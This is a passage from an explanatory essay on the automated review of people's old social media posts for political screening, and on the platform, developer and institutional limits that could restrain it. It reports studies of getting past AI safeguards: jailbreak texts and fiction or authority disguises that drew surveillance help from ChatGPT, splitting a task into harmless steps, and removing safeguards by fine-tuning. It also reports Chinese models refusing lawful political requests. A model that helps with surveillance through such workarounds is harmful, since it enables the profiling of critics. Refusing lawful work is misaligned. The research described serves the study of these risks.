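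Automatic expiry avoids this problem, because nobody can infer an author's worries from a post that disappears on schedule. Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers, lets users choose an age at which it deletes their posts. Someone who writes 200 posts a year and keeps them for one year has 200 posts online after a decade instead of 2,000. If a review wrongly flags one post per thousand, the chance of at least one false flag falls from 86 to 18 percent (section 5). But Mastodon servers pass posts to each other, and a server can ignore a request to delete its copy. The author also loses the surrounding discussion, which might have shown that a remark was a joke.

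A private account keeps out strangers and their software, but not acquaintances. Maria Ruhtenberg lost her job in Iowa because one of her Facebook friends complained (section 7). Governments can also make applicants unlock their accounts, as the United States does for student visas. In a May 2025 cable about people bound for Harvard University, the State Department told consular officers that a private account, or no online presence, might indicate evasiveness.

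### Limits on copying

Platforms can make it expensive to copy posts in bulk. If a platform charged half a cent per post, the 3 billion posts in section 4's example would cost 15 million dollars, about 400 times the cost of reading them with a small language model. Charging for posts would not stop a government that can order the platform to hand them over.

Platforms can also forbid surveillance in their contracts with companies that use their data. Outsiders have tended to prompt enforcement. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California obtained police records about Geofeedia, a company that sold police a tool for searching posts by location and had promoted it for monitoring protests. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, which had been supplying Geofeedia with data, cut off its access. The following year Facebook and Instagram explicitly banned the use of their data in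 surveillance tools.

A contract has less effect on a company that copies pages without permission. In 2023 Meta sued the surveillance firm Voyager Labs, alleging that the firm had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data on over 600,000 Facebook users. A year later a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not stop another company, Bright Data, from copying public pages while logged out. A platform therefore has a stronger legal position if it shows posts only to logged-in users, but its users then reach fewer readers.

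Research archives need their own limits. In 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift, a project that copied nearly all of the site's public comments for researchers. It later restored access only for Reddit's moderators, but copies that people had already downloaded stayed in circulation. The U.S. Library of Congress collected public tweets until the end of 2017 and kept them closed to readers for years. Closing an archive protects speakers, but it would also have prevented much of the research in sections 5 and 8. An archive could instead let researchers run searches on its own computers and take away only totals. Nobody could learn anything about the nurse from the share of comments in 2016 that opposed the alliance. This protects speakers only as long as the archive can refuse a ministry that asks for names.

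### Pseudonyms and writing style

A pseudonym protects people less than it used to, mainly because of the facts they mention. Lermen and colleagues cite an older finding that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87 percent of Americans. They also tested their agent on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published, where scientists described how they used AI. Of 33 who had talked about their past research, the agent named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, though the researchers had to judge these matches by hand.

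Disguising one's style worked well against older software. In experiments published in 2012, Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt asked untrained volunteers to hide their style, and the author-recognition programs of the time did about as badly as guessing. But a nurse who has a model rewrite her comments in officialese still reveals that she works nights on a children's ward in a particular town. Leaving out such facts, or changing accounts before they accumulate, should help more. In the film forums described in section 4, the system rarely matched people who had discussed only one film in both places. A speaker who changes accounts, however, loses the old account's readers and reputation.

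Platforms can help by not keeping the email address or phone number linked to an account. When a U.S. grand jury demanded user data from the messaging service Signal in 2016, Signal could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected. Most social networks keep far more, partly to recover lost accounts and fight spam.

### What AI developers forbid

Reviewers who use a commercial language model to judge posts must accept its developer's rules. The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy* with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Anthropic's policy comes closest to describing the review of old speech. Its bans include tracking someone's online activity without consent "through analysis of previously collected data". It has been in force since 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents.

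| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching or profiling people | No tracking without consent, no unmasking of pseudonyms in order to surveil or harm, no scoring of social behaviour without notice or consent | No profiling, social scoring or inferring of sensitive attributes | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
| Decisions about jobs | A qualified person must review the AI's recommendation, and the applicant must learn that AI was involved | Human review of high-stakes actions | Human supervision of harmful automated decisions |
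| Exceptions | Special contracts with some government customers | Case by case, including for national security and law enforcement | Where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm |

None of the three explicitly bans inferring political opinions from text. Anthropic mentions political opinions only in a ban on biometric systems, and OpenAI does not say which "sensitive attributes" it means. A hospital could also try to meet the consent rules by adding a sentence to its application form, and an applicant who needs the job will sign it. Anthropic's rules on job decisions exempt internal summaries and analysis that are not the recommendation itself. A report that lists the nurse's comments with dates and links, but gives no verdict, might be exempt.

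OpenAI goes further in its principles for national security work. It refuses to help governments "retaliate against people for the lawful exercise of rights", or infer sensitive traits about identifiable people to disadvantage them. But these limits appear under the heading of mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI defines as surveillance of people within a government's own jurisdiction, so they would cover a Turkish student in Boston but perhaps not one applying for a visa in Istanbul.

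Enforcing any of this is difficult because each request looks harmless. A request to check whether a comment criticises a military alliance looks the same from a doctoral student as from a personnel office. The developer can see the pattern across requests, since the cheap version of section 4's review would send 120 million with the same instructions. A customer can make that pattern harder to see by removing names from the comments and dividing the work among several accounts. Lermen and colleagues describe a researcher who got past safeguards by splitting the job of identifying the interviewed scientists into harmless-looking steps. Their own agent did the job without this workaround.

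### Bans and refusals

In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a program meant to find human rights demonstrations on social media and send the results to Chinese authorities (Hussain, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, 2026). OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes further bans for planning surveillance and profiling critics. According to news reports, OpenAI's investigators believed the program from the February case ran on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. If so, the ban kept its builders from using ChatGPT through those accounts but did not stop the program from running.

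Hussain also tested how ChatGPT responds to requests for help with surveillance, sending 110 requests through the public website between March and May 2026, each in a new session without logging in. The requests covered seven areas, including camera networks, monitoring code and the targeting of individuals.

Half of the requests were in plain language, and ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of those 55. Hussain repeated the other 22 with a short added text meant to get around safeguards, and 8 succeeded. The remaining 55 requests used disguises such as a fictional story or a claim of official authority, and ChatGPT helped with 40. In four cases it declined but still supplied code for a narrower version of the task.

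These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error, and some ask for designs of systems that companies sell legally, such as number-plate readers. One person judged all the answers, although labels from two AI models matched the human labels 85 to 96 percent of the time. The study also tested advice about building systems, and a ministry that only wants posts scored needs hardly any advice.

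Developers can also use refusals to restrict speakers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government in each request.

| Setting of the request | Refused by four Chinese models | Refused by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
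| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| A fictional place | 29% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models also refused 60 percent of requests to help organise people, compared with 33 percent of requests to help express an opinion. They were more likely to refuse requests for help with organising even when it supported the government. Liu and colleagues can't say whether Chinese regulation caused this, because training data and company policies differ too. But a state that can influence what a model refuses could presumably also press the developer to stop the model from refusing loyalty screening.

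A high refusal rate is also weak protection. In preliminary results from a separate set of requests, an automated search for new wordings got the Chinese models to help with about three quarters of the requests they had first refused in English. Across all the models, those that refused more often were not harder to get around.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the U.S. government put heavy pressure on Anthropic over its limits on the use of Claude. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Few American laws stop an official from reading public posts (section 9), so a contract that allowed every lawful use would allow most reviews of old posts.

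On 27 February and 3 March, after the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these measures, and in it Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". In August she struck down the designation made under one law and the wider bans, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety.

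On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law, by two votes to one. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. That concern applies much more to weapons and battle planning than to reviewing old posts, which isn't urgent. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

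Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, so other developers know how expensive a refusal can be. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon right after the talks collapsed, yet it lists mass domestic surveillance among its three "red lines". The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could keep limits that had just lost its rival a contract.

AI developers may be able to limit this use partly through the wording of their contracts. After protests from users and employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published added terms that forbid the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from deliberately using the system to spy on "U.S. persons and nationals" at home. EFF doubts that the reference to existing law restrains the government much. In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" include citizens and permanent residents but not students on visas.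 An OpenAI official also said that the contract does not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of U.S. law that governs most work of the CIA and the National Security Agency (Fortune, 2026).

Neither company's limit would protect most of the people whose posts consular officers review, because they are foreigners applying from abroad.

### Models that anyone can run

All these rules depend on the developer being able to see what customers do and cut them off. People can run open-weight models on their own computers, where the developer can't see their requests or cut off their access.

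Liu and colleagues point out that a copied model loses the filters on the provider's service but keeps any refusals trained into its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But whoever has the copy can retrain the weights. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, and had similar success with the open-weight Llama 2.

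Open-weight models are also good enough for much of the work. The German researchers in section 5 used one to label tens of thousands of Facebook posts, and two of the five systems that best identified interviewees in section 4 relied on open-weight models. The review described in section 4 would process about 240 billion tokens, including instructions and scores. If each server handled 20,000 tokens a second, ten servers would finish in about two weeks.

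Developers' rules can still hinder reviewers who lack the staff to run their own systems, such as town councils. They also matter to a screening firm that wants the best available model and would be seriously harmed by a public ban. They are unlikely to constrain a security service for either reason.

### Rules for the reviewers

Reviewing bodies can also limit their own reviews, or a court or parliament can impose limits on them. These limits help mainly where officials intend to apply their rule fairly, or where someone outside can check whether they do.

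The most basic safeguard is a fixed criterion. If the health ministry must publish its rule, with a date, before it searches, it can't write the rule after seeing the results to fit the people it dislikes. Publishing the rule helps little if it is as vague as "undermined the alliance". The annotators in section 5 agreed far more often about specific comparisons than about what a writer implied, so the ministry should have to name specific kinds of remark.

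With a cutoff date, the ministry ignores everything written before the rule existed, or more than a few years ago. Software should filter out the older posts before anyone reads them, because an official who has seen a shocking remark from 2016 will find it hard to disregard. A cutoff also reduces false flags, as automatic expiry does, by leaving fewer posts to check for each person. Lustration had both age limits and end dates, and governments kept extending the end dates (section 3).

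A search log records who looked up whom, when, and under which version of the rule. It would expose the manager in section 8 who searched 20 unwanted employees and ignored the other 180. Officials do get caught through such logs. An Associated Press investigation in 2016 counted more than 325 cases over three years in which American police officers and staff were fired, suspended or resigned after misusing confidential databases. But a log can't record a search on an official's own phone, and someone outside the office has to read the log.

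Notice lets people answer. The ministry would tell everyone it searches, including those it hires, and show them the flagged posts with the surrounding discussion. The nurse could then explain that she was quoting her cousin, or that a stranger with her name wrote the comment. Credit reports suggest how many errors this can uncover. In a study that the U.S. Federal Trade Commission published in 2013, about 1,000 people checked their own reports, and roughly one in five got at least one report corrected after disputing it. Notice helps less when the facts are right and the dispute is about what a remark means.

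An independent auditor could test the whole system with little work. Checking 400 randomly chosen flags would measure precision to within about five percentage points and take 67 hours at ten minutes each. The auditor could also add invented files with known answers to see whether officials reject wrong flags. These tests can't show that the rule is just, because a program can apply a bad rule accurately. An auditor who shares the ministry's views may also see nothing wrong with the rule.

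Finally, the ministry can delete its results once it has decided, so that a later government can't reopen old cases as Eisenhower's did (section 2). Deletion protects applicants less than it would have in 1953, because anyone who still has the posts can score them again for 36,000 dollars. It can also make abuse harder to count, as with the Radicals Decree (section 2). Under a better rule, the ministry would delete the names and scores, send the totals, criteria and search logs to an outside archive, and let each applicant keep a copy of their own file.
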